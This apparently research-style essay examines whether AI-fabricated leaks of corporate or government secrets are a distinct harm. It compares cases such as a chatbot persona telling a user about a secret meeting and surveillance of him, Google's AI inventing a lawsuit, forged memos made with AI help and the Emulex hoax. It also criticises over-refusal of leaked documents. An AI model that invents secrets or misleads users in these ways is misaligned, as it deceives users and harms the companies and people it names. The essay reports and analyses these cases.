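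> I have no access to classified information, and I know of no public evidence that confirms this aircraft exists. The name Aurora appeared in a US budget document in the 1980s. Ben Rich, who had run Lockheed's secret-aircraft division, later wrote that it referred to funding for the B-2 bomber competition. The speeds people quote for Aurora are speculation.

This answer gives the user a real document and a named witness to look up. It attributes the explanation to Rich without presenting it as fact, which is sensible because someone who spent a career keeping aircraft secret might have had reasons to play down another one.

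The merger question carries the most financial risk. A shareholder asks whether a company is about to agree to a takeover. One poor answer invents a board vote on Thursday and people close to the deal. Another borrows a phrase from corporate lawyers, "I can't comment on pending transactions", which implies that a transaction is pending. A better answer would be:

> Neither company has announced a takeover, and I have no inside information. A newspaper reported on Monday, citing unnamed sources, that the companies had discussed a price of $50 a share. The target's shares have risen from $40 to $46 since then.

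If the user wants an estimate, the share price offers one. Assume that the shares would reach $50 if the deal went through and return to $40 if it didn't:

implied chance of a deal = (46 − 40) ÷ (50 − 40) = 60%

But the estimate depends on the newspaper report being accurate. If someone planted the story, the 60% measures how many investors believed it, and a chatbot that quoted the figure without this warning would help spread the rumour. The chatbot also should not treat the lack of an announcement as strong evidence against a deal.

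A chatbot can be useful here without giving investment advice. In the 2025 Spec, a user asks whether to buy shares in Acme. The recommended answer declines to give direct advice but offers to look up analysts' reports and set out the cases for and against. OpenAI counts an answer as a violation if it only declines and tells the user to think about their goals and finances.

### How the answer reads in a screenshot

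People often share only part of a chatbot's answer, as they did with the DeepSeek screenshots. Anyone could have cropped Bard's answer about the iPhone 18 to show only its table of "rumored specs".

One way to check an answer is to read a single sentence of it alone and ask whether that sentence would mislead a stranger. "September is the most likely month if a new one comes out this year" is fairly safe because it includes the uncertainty along with the month. "Launch: September. Price: $849" would mislead even if the answer opened with a warning, because the stranger wouldn't see the warning. A table of specifications is especially risky for an unannounced product because each cell looks like an established fact.

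This style makes answers more repetitive, which is a drawback because most users never post a screenshot. It also can't stop a forger, who can cut a sentence in half or type a false answer into a copy of the chat window. It mainly protects people from users who believe what they are posting and share it carelessly.

### Forecasts and false precision

Some people would prefer chatbots not to estimate secret dates at all. People can repeat a number without its explanation, and "75%" sounds as though someone measured it. A popular chatbot may also give the same estimate to thousands of users. Once some of them post it online, it starts to work like a planted claim.

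People have to plan around decisions that companies haven't announced. A shop has to decide how many old phones to order, and an analyst has to assume a launch date in a revenue model. If a chatbot refuses to help, they may go to a less careful rumour site. A competent human analyst with no inside information would also offer a forecast based on past launches.

The case for forecasts seems stronger, provided the answer includes enough evidence for the reader to repeat the calculation. That requirement limits how precise the forecast can be. Ten past launches can support a forecast of the month of the next one, but not of an exact date such as 14 September. No amount of public evidence can reveal an unannounced codename.

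### Fiction, satire and memo templates

Inventing information is not dishonest when the user has asked for it. In one of OpenAI's 2025 examples, a user writing a satirical article about the economy asks for made-up official statistics, and the model is right to comply. The user knows the figures are false, but the article's readers may not. The same edition asks models not to mislead third parties by default, so the two principles can conflict.

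Refusing all fiction about real organisations would protect powerful companies from ridicule, since satire often depends on using the real name. A compulsory label can also spoil a joke. But some viewers took the fake *Grand Theft Auto VI* clip seriously, although its maker called it a joke.

A model can often reduce the risk by making the fiction too absurd for anyone to act on. A memo in which a chief executive orders every meeting to take place on a trampoline is still obviously a joke in a screenshot, but one announcing a two-week delay to the company's results could move the share price, even if the user meant it as satire. For the second memo, the model could suggest an invented company name or put "fictional" in the memo's heading, where it is harder to crop out than a warning above it.

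Templates are harder because honest and dishonest users can make identical requests. A security trainer may want a fake internal memo for a phishing exercise, and a business school may want one for a class on crisis management. Christopher Woolcott, who forged a bank letter, may have asked ChatGPT for the same template as an honest borrower would. Placeholders such as "[bank name]" are a reasonable default. They barely inconvenience the trainer, though a forger can also fill them in within a minute.

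The 2025 Spec advised models to assume good intentions and never to question users about their purpose when deciding whether to refuse, though it required refusal if a user revealed an illicit aim. Asking might not stop a forger, who could lie. OpenAI also acknowledged that scams are hard to prevent through a model's behaviour, because the harm comes from how people use the text afterwards. It deals with scams mainly in other ways, which can include monitoring accounts. A model can still judge the request itself. A request for a letter from a named real bank, signed by a named employee and confirming £217 million in an account, goes well beyond a template, and the model should refuse to write it as a finished document.

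### When caution fails reporters and analysts

A model trained to be careful about secrets may start refusing to discuss anything marked "Confidential". Such a refusal would have been little use to Casey Newton when he received the 18-page Uber forgery, because he needed help finding what was wrong with it. Reporters, lawyers and historians have good reasons to discuss leaked documents, some of which are real.

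OpenAI's 2025 rules gave such users some protection. They barred models from avoiding a topic merely because it was sensitive, and one example of a violation was answering a question about the Tiananmen Square protests with "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope." Models could also translate or summarise sensitive text that a user supplied, as long as they did not add to it or fill in missing parts. The same limit would suit suspected leaks, because a model that guesses a blacked-out name adds a fabricated leak to what may be a real document.

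A clean summary can make a forged document more believable. A model can reduce this risk by attributing each claim ("the document alleges that Uber scores its drivers") and by separating what it could check from what it couldn't. It should not call a document genuine just because the style is convincing.

A model should refuse some requests even when the information is real and the model could find it, such as a request for the home address of someone in hiding. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's revised Spec puts more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private personal information when it explains the purpose of its highest-level rules. The reply "I won't help find this person's address" is honest because it describes the model's choice without implying that the model already has the address.

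### What developers have tested

OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) measured how closely they followed the version in force before the October revision. The test has 596 short conversations covering 225 points in the document. A grading model scores each response five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and the response counts as compliant if the median is 6 or 7.

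GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. GPT-5 Thinking was also the grader, so it may have favoured answers like its own. Guo and Wolfe reduced this risk by giving the grader a short marking guide for each conversation and checking the guides against human judgments of sample answers.

These scores are weak evidence of how models handle secrets. The test averages fewer than three conversations per point. A model that broke a rule 20% of the time would still pass three independent tests of it about half the time (0.8³ = 0.512). The conversations also describe simple, everyday situations and leave out trick questions, which people often use to try to extract a confidential prompt. Guo and Wolfe plan to add harder cases and caution against taking the absolute scores too seriously.

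Researchers have tested some other parts of a good answer. Kirichenko and colleagues, for example, tested a system prompt on when to abstain. But nobody seems to have tested whether readers infer a secret from "I can't share that", or whether a warning in the same sentence survives cropping better than one at the top of the answer. Both would be easy to study by showing people different replies to the same merger question, some complete and some cropped, and asking how likely they think a merger is and whether they would buy the shares.

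## Whether fabricated leaks are a distinct kind of harm

A shareholder who loses money because a chatbot invented a merger is in much the same position as one who believed a false newspaper story. Fabricated leaks need their own category only if they cause a new kind of injury, or cause familiar ones in a way that calls for different defences. The table compares the main cases and includes Wolf River Electric for contrast, because Google's AI invented a public lawsuit against the company rather than confidential information.

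| Case | Route | People misled | People hurt | Measured loss | Time to correction | What the AI added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iFlytek article | Model fabrication or forged leak | Some investors | The company, and shareholders who sold low | Shares down 4.26% at the close, cause uncertain | Hours | The text of the article |
| Rumoured stakes in DeepSeek | Possibly planted claims | Some investors | Possibly people who bought near the peak | None established | Days to weeks | Answers that looked like confirmation |
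| Amazon Q | Model fabrication or a real leak | Unknown | Engineers called in at the weekend | None published | Denial within days, never settled | The disputed answers |
| Touchstone bid | Forged leak | Nobody for long | Touchstone's executives | None in the market | Before publication | Templates and guidance |
| Delivery whistleblower | Forged leak | Reddit users and, briefly, a reporter | Uber Eats, DoorDash and reporters | None published | A day for the first denial, about four for exposure | A badge and probably an 18-page document |
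| La Paz water recording | Forged leak | Unknown | Bolivia's government and worried residents | None published | Not reported | Probably help with the script |
| Grok and Adam Hourican | Model fabrication | One user | The user, with others at risk | Fear for his life, no reported financial loss | Weeks | The secret meeting and the surveillance |
| Wolf River Electric | Model fabrication, but no secret | Customers | The company | About $390,000 in identified lost sales | More than 14 months | A lawsuit that no source reported |

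Only Wolf River, a solar company, can name customers who left after seeing the false claim, and anyone could have checked that claim by searching court records for the lawsuit. The other losses are unknown, disputed or hard to put a price on, but they are not necessarily small. Wolf River can show a court its cancelled contracts, whereas nobody records the hours that reporters spend on a hoax.

### The argument for a separate category

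The case for treating fabricated leaks as distinct has four steps:

1. Outsiders cannot check a claim about something that an organisation keeps secret.
2. The organisation can check the claim, but may pay a price for publishing the answer.
3. Corrections are therefore slower or weaker than they are for ordinary falsehoods.
4. AI systems increase the number of such claims, or make people readier to believe them.

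Secrecy alone might distinguish fabricated leaks from other falsehoods. But they count as a distinct harm of AI only if AI also makes them more common or more believable.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders usually can't check the secret itself, but they can often check related details that could expose a deception. China's public company register lists the direct shareholders of a limited company such as DeepSeek, so an investor could have tested part of the rumour in minutes, though an indirect stake would have taken longer to trace. Touchstone's directors could ask which deals Griffon Partners had done. Casey Newton could test the Uber Eats badge for a watermark.

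A chatbot's plain-text answer gives a reader much less to check, because there may be no document, sender or badge to examine. Hourican looked up the people Ani had named, and finding that they existed made him more confident that a meeting was real, though he had no way to verify it. The premise is therefore strongest for model fabrications. It also applies to falsehoods unrelated to leaks, such as a rumour about what happened inside someone's marriage.

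People may also give a claim more weight because it is secret. *The Secrecy Heuristic* reports three experiments on American foreign policy. In one, participants gave secret information more weight than public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates. In another, they judged documents supposedly from the State Department and the National Security Council to be of higher quality when the documents were secret. In the third, they thought better of other people's decisions when these were based on secret information. The information was otherwise identical, according to the researchers' summary in The New York Times, *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*

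These results support the idea that a false secret can be more persuasive than the same falsehood presented as public knowledge. But the documents in the experiments supposedly came from government bodies that hold secrets. A chatbot or an anonymous Reddit account might not get the same benefit, because a sceptical reader could ask how it had learned the secret.

### What a denial costs

Several organisations in the table, including iFlytek and Bolivia's government, denied the false claims without obvious harm to themselves, because the denials revealed no real secret. DoorDash denied the accusations in a post that had not named it. Its chief corporate affairs officer told Axios that if people were discussing "a platform like ours", the company wanted them to know the accusations were not about DoorDash. A denial like that may introduce the accusation to people who had not heard it, but nobody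 has measured whether this happened.

The harm is greater when an organisation has real secrets of the same kind, as Amazon did with its data centres. Mergers are the clearest commercial example. In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), investors sued a company because they had sold their shares after it publicly denied, three times, that it was in merger talks when it was. The US Supreme Court held that false statements about merger talks can be grounds for a claim, even before the companies have agreed on a price. A company in talks therefore can't safely deny them, though it can usually decline to comment. But if it denies rumours whenever there are no talks, declining to comment will suggest that there are some. The Court acknowledged this difficulty, which also leads government agencies neither to confirm nor to deny. A company that hopes to keep a future deal quiet so has a reason not to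 deny an invented one today.

Companies don't always follow this logic. Alibaba vice-president Yan Qiao denied the rumour of a stake in DeepSeek the same day, calling it "fake news" in a personal WeChat post, according to Reuters' *Alibaba exec says reports that it plans to invest in DeepSeek* (2025). Alibaba got a quick correction, but if it stays silent about the next rumour, investors may infer that it is true. The premise holds for mergers, product launches and classified programmes, but mostly not for invented misconduct, which an innocent organisation can deny without revealing anything it wants to protect.

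### Whether corrections are slower or weaker

The known cases do not show that secrecy delays correction. iFlytek replied to its investors within hours, and DoorDash answered the Reddit post within a day. But the false claim that Wolf River faced a lawsuit was still appearing in November 2025, more than 14 months after employees found it, although public records showed no such lawsuit. Google's AI also again described James Keene as serving a life sentence a year after he first complained.

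Those delays arose because an AI system can write a false claim again each time somebody asks. A company therefore has to stop its model from producing every version of the false answer, whereas a newspaper can correct a story once. A claim can be about secret information and also be regenerated in this way, as Bard's claim about Gmail was. Two years after denying it, Google was still warning users that Gemini might repeat it. This is the best example in the record of a fabricated leak that persisted after it was corrected, though nobody has shown that it did Google much harm.

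Some denials also failed to reverse a price movement, as Merit's did, but its buyers may not have cared whether the rumour was true.

A larger problem is that the known cases are the ones somebody exposed. Suppose companies deny 30 of every 100 fabricated leaks within a day and never comment on the other 70. If researchers hear only about the 30, they will conclude that corrections take less than a day, even though most of the false claims were never corrected. The other 70 may survive as rumours, or people may remember them as real leaks. So the cases in the table don't support the third premise, but they can't refute it either.

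Researchers could get around this problem by studying product launches, because the release eventually reveals the truth whether or not the company comments. They could collect false launch dates for unannounced products and false claims about products already on sale, then compare how long forums and chatbots kept repeating each kind. They would have to match the two groups for product popularity, since a false claim about a famous phone would attract more attention and more corrections.

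A regulator can sometimes speak when a company won't. According to Reuters, Chinese state media said in March 2025 that the country's securities regulator would do more to dispel stock-market rumours. If a regulator denied only some rumours, it would create the same risk as a company that did so.

### Whether AI adds to the supply

AI makes it easier to produce false reports. Sun Zheyuan generated and posted seventeen articles about a soda ash producer on two days. Alexios Mantzarlis told Platformer that language models are "weapons of mass fabrication" because they let hoaxers send reporters far more evidence that deserves a review than they could before.

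It is harder to show that people see more fabricated leaks as a result. Forgers who write more documents may not reach proportionately more people, and nobody has a reliable count of forged memos from before 2022 to compare with a count from today. OpenAI, quoted by Antoniuk, said the Russian and Iranian operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" and used AI to make some of the work easier.

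### Whether people trust an AI's claims more

Experiments on labels suggest that people don't trust a statement more just because an AI made it. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants read comments with different source labels, some containing logical fallacies, and rated how much they trusted them. Among the 415 participants who correctly identified their label, comments attributed to a human averaged 3.69, compared with 2.88 for those attributed to an AI and 2.71 for those with no label. The difference between the human and AI labels was statistically significant, but the difference between the AI label and no label was not. Two joint labels, "Human+AI" and "AI+Human", averaged 3.34 and 2.98.

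*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier studies, describes similar results. An argument credited to an "AI expert" persuaded people less than the same text credited to a human expert. In experiments the survey discusses, Zhang and Gosline found that people preferred AI-written marketing and advocacy to human-written versions when they did not know the source, but judged the same content more favourably if they thought a person had written it.

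That combination helps a forger who posts an AI-written memo as a leak from an employee, because the forger gets both the quality of the AI's writing and the trust people give to human sources. It helps less when someone posts a screenshot of a chatbot's answer, as people did with the DeepSeek rumours.

A screenshot or a chat may still persuade people for other reasons, such as the links in the answer. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people use the Copilot chatbot built into Microsoft's Edge browser. Citations made the answers seem more trustworthy, but participants did not feel a need to check them. When they did check a fact, they often went to the same sources the chatbot had used. The study had too few participants to show how common this behaviour is.

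Participants in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) judged answers largely by their sources, and spoke well of news organisations, government websites and academic papers. One wanted "three different places, three different sources". A true secret could rarely meet that standard, so asking for three sources offers some protection against a chatbot that cites nothing, but little against a planted claim, because a person like Jeffrey Phillips can post the same made-up claim in three places. Several participants had also seen AI systems make up links.

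None of these experiments combined an AI source with a claimed secret. To find out whether the combination matters, researchers could show the same false claim to four groups, varying whether it came from a chatbot or a forum post and whether it was described as secret or public. They would then calculate:

extra effect = (secret from chatbot − public from chatbot) − (secret from forum − public from forum)

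Suppose that average belief in the chatbot's claims, on a scale of 0 to 100, is 60 for the secret and 35 for the public claim. For the same claims from the forum, it is 30 and 20. Secrecy then adds 25 points for the chatbot and 10 for the forum, so the extra effect of combining secrecy with a chatbot is 15 points. If the extra effect were zero, secrecy and chatbots might each still make a claim more believable, but combining them would add nothing further. The extra effect could also be negative if readers realised that a chatbot had no way of knowing the secret.

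### The Emulex hoax of August 2000

A forger who used no AI caused far larger recorded losses than any case in the table. Mark Jakob, 23, had worked for Internet Wire, which distributed press releases. The SEC (2000), the US securities regulator, alleged that he had sold short 3,000 shares in Emulex, a Californian technology company, at an average of $80 each. A short seller sells borrowed shares and hopes to buy them back for less. Emulex instead rose to more than $113, leaving Jakob with a paper loss of over $97,000.

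On the evening of 24 August 2000, he used a college computer to email Internet Wire, pretending to act for Emulex. The attached press release falsely stated that the SEC was investigating Emulex's accounts, that its chief executive had resigned and that the company would revise its earnings from a profit to a loss.

| Time on 25 August | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:30 | Internet Wire issues the release |
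| 10:13 | A news service publishes a headline based on it |
| 10:13 to 10:29 | Investors trade 2.3 million shares, and the price falls from $103.94 to $43.00 |
| 10:29 | Nasdaq halts trading after Emulex says the release is false |
| Close | The shares, trading again, finish at $105.75 |

Emulex temporarily lost $2.2 billion in market value. The SEC's *United States of America v. Mark Simeon Jakob* (2001) puts investors' losses at $110 million, about 5% of that figure. People who held their shares through the 16 minutes recovered everything by the close, but people who sold near the bottom did not. Investors' losses were roughly 450 times Jakob's profit, which was over $54,000 from closing his short position and over $186,000 from 3,500 shares he then bought and held for three days.

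He pleaded guilty to two counts of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, and a judge sentenced him to 44 months in prison. In the civil case, a court ordered him to give up about $353,000, including interest, and pay a $102,642 penalty, according to the SEC's *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001).

The release was a fake official announcement, so it was not strictly a leak, but only insiders and the SEC could check its claims. It did its damage because it reached investors through a service they trusted. Jakob knew how that service worked, and a language model would have saved him only the time he spent writing. Emulex could also deny the claims easily and effectively, since its chief executive had not resigned and the company could say so without revealing anything confidential.

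A more recent hoax also relied on a trusted channel. Eric Council Jr. conspired with others to take over the SEC's X account and falsely announce that the agency had approved exchange-traded funds holding Bitcoin, according to the US Department of Justice's *Alabama Man Sentenced to 14 Months*. The price of Bitcoin jumped after the announcement appeared in January 2024, and the SEC actually approved such funds the next day.

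### How much of the harm is new

The Emulex case shows that decades ago people could already invent corporate secrets, move a share price and go to prison for it. Existing law also dealt with Woolcott, through a 2006 fraud statute and a 1981 forgery statute. Wolf River can seek compensation under defamation law. These laws don't cover some losses, such as the sales a manufacturer loses when customers wait for a product that a chatbot invented. But false gossip from a human source causes the same uncompensated loss, so this gap doesn't make fabricated leaks a distinct kind of harm.

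AI's contribution to Woolcott's and the Russian operators' forgeries was also modest, and its effect on the Chinese share prices is unproven.

Adam Hourican's case is much harder to compare with an old hoax. Jakob wrote a false statement because he wanted money, and it worked because thousands of people saw it. Nobody at xAI decided to tell Hourican about a secret meeting, nobody profited from his belief, and no investor or reporter was in the conversation to object. A human stalker or con artist could have told him a similar story, but would have had to choose him as a victim and spend two weeks on him. A chatbot can do this to a user without anyone knowing. Hourican's fear was a familiar kind of harm, but there was no deceiver of the kind fraud investigators normally look for.

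### How risk taxonomies classify invented secrets

The existing lists of AI risks scatter fabricated leaks across several categories. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, gathered 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks, and updated their collection for publication in a journal in 2026. They classify each risk by its cause and by its effect. The category for leaks covers AI systems that obtain or leak sensitive information, or that "correctly" infer it, so an invented secret does not belong there. Here is how the repository's categories would apply to four of the cases:

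| Case | Cause | Intent | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ani's account of a meeting at xAI | AI | Unintentional | False or misleading information |
| Woolcott's takeover bid | Human | Intentional | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
| The La Paz recording | Human | Intentional | Disinformation and influence at scale |
| The planted twerking button | Other | Other | False or misleading information, or disinformation |

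The planted claim fits badly because Phillips meant to deceive, while Google's AI repeated his claim without meaning to. The repository puts risks that arise from an interaction between people and AI under "Other", along with risks whose cause is unclear. "Other" accounts for 21% of the risks the researchers coded. Hourican's case could also fall under overreliance on AI. A developer who searched the repository for harms involving secrets would therefore find real leaks but miss all four of these cases.

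Classifying fabricated leaks under several different harms can be useful. A bank wants to find Woolcott's letter under fraud, and an election official wants to find the La Paz recording under disinformation. *Generative AI Misuse* (2024) instead divides forgeries by technique. "Counterfeit" means imitating an original work or style and presenting the copy as authentic, which fits a letter with HSBC's logo. "Falsification" means depicting invented events, places or objects as real. Those terms help people who study forgers' methods, but they classify deliberate misuse, so they do not cover a model that invents a secret unprompted.

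### How incident databases record them

Incident databases classify past events, and their labels can depend on how a reporter told the story. In July 2025 Chinese media reported that DeepSeek had apologised to the actor Wang Yibo for linking him to a criminal case. The company's chatbot had written the apology, citing a court judgment that did not exist, and the company itself had issued none. The apology was presented as a public statement, so it was not a fabricated leak, but it came from the same confusion between a chatbot and the company behind it.

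The OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation About Wang Yibo Highlights Risks of Model Hallucination* collects news articles about the episode, each with a machine-written note on how to classify it. Most are labelled "incident", meaning that harm had occurred. One is labelled "hazard", meaning that harm was only plausible, because the article did not describe any. Several are labelled "complementary information", in some cases because the article was a guide to spotting fakes. Two articles from the same outlet on the same day received different labels.

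The labels can also overstate what is known. The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Article Causes iFlytek Stock Crash* records both reputational and economic harm, and its machine-written reasoning calls the AI system's role "pivotal", but the share prices do not support such a definite conclusion.

Incidents are also hard to count. The AI Incident Database groups ten false reports, most of them from Sichuan, in a single entry, number 836, which its editors describe as "an editorial challenge". In one report, a person allegedly altered news of a bus crash in Chongqing to invent a similar crash in Chengdu. Because one entry can cover many reports, the number of entries is a poor guide to whether AI is increasing the supply of fabricated leaks.

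### Separate tests and records for familiar injuries

The evidence best supports a middle position: fabricated leaks mostly cause injuries that the law already recognises, but secrecy changes which defences work. Phishing is similar. A person who loses money to a fake bank email is a victim of fraud, but security teams count phishing separately because email filters and staff training can reduce it, though they would not stop a dishonest accountant.

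The usual accuracy scores can hide a tendency to invent secrets, so developers have good reason to test for it separately, even if each invented secret does no more harm than an ordinary mistake. Forged leaks call for different work, such as watermarks and checks on a supposed insider's identity, which the same test would not measure.

A new top-level category for fabricated leaks would add to the confusion over how risks are named. Slattery and his colleagues built their repository partly because existing frameworks used different words for the same risk and the same word for different risks. A new category would also separate Woolcott's case from the other frauds that investigators want to compare it with. A database could instead keep its present categories and tag any false claim that someone presents as non-public.

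The tag would be more useful if each entry also recorded the exact question and answer, whether the AI originated the claim or repeated it, who could refute it, and when they did. The iFlytek entry would then show that a user asked for a risk warning, and that the company was able to deny the allegation and did so the same day. It would also list as unknown which chatbot wrote the article and what the user intended.
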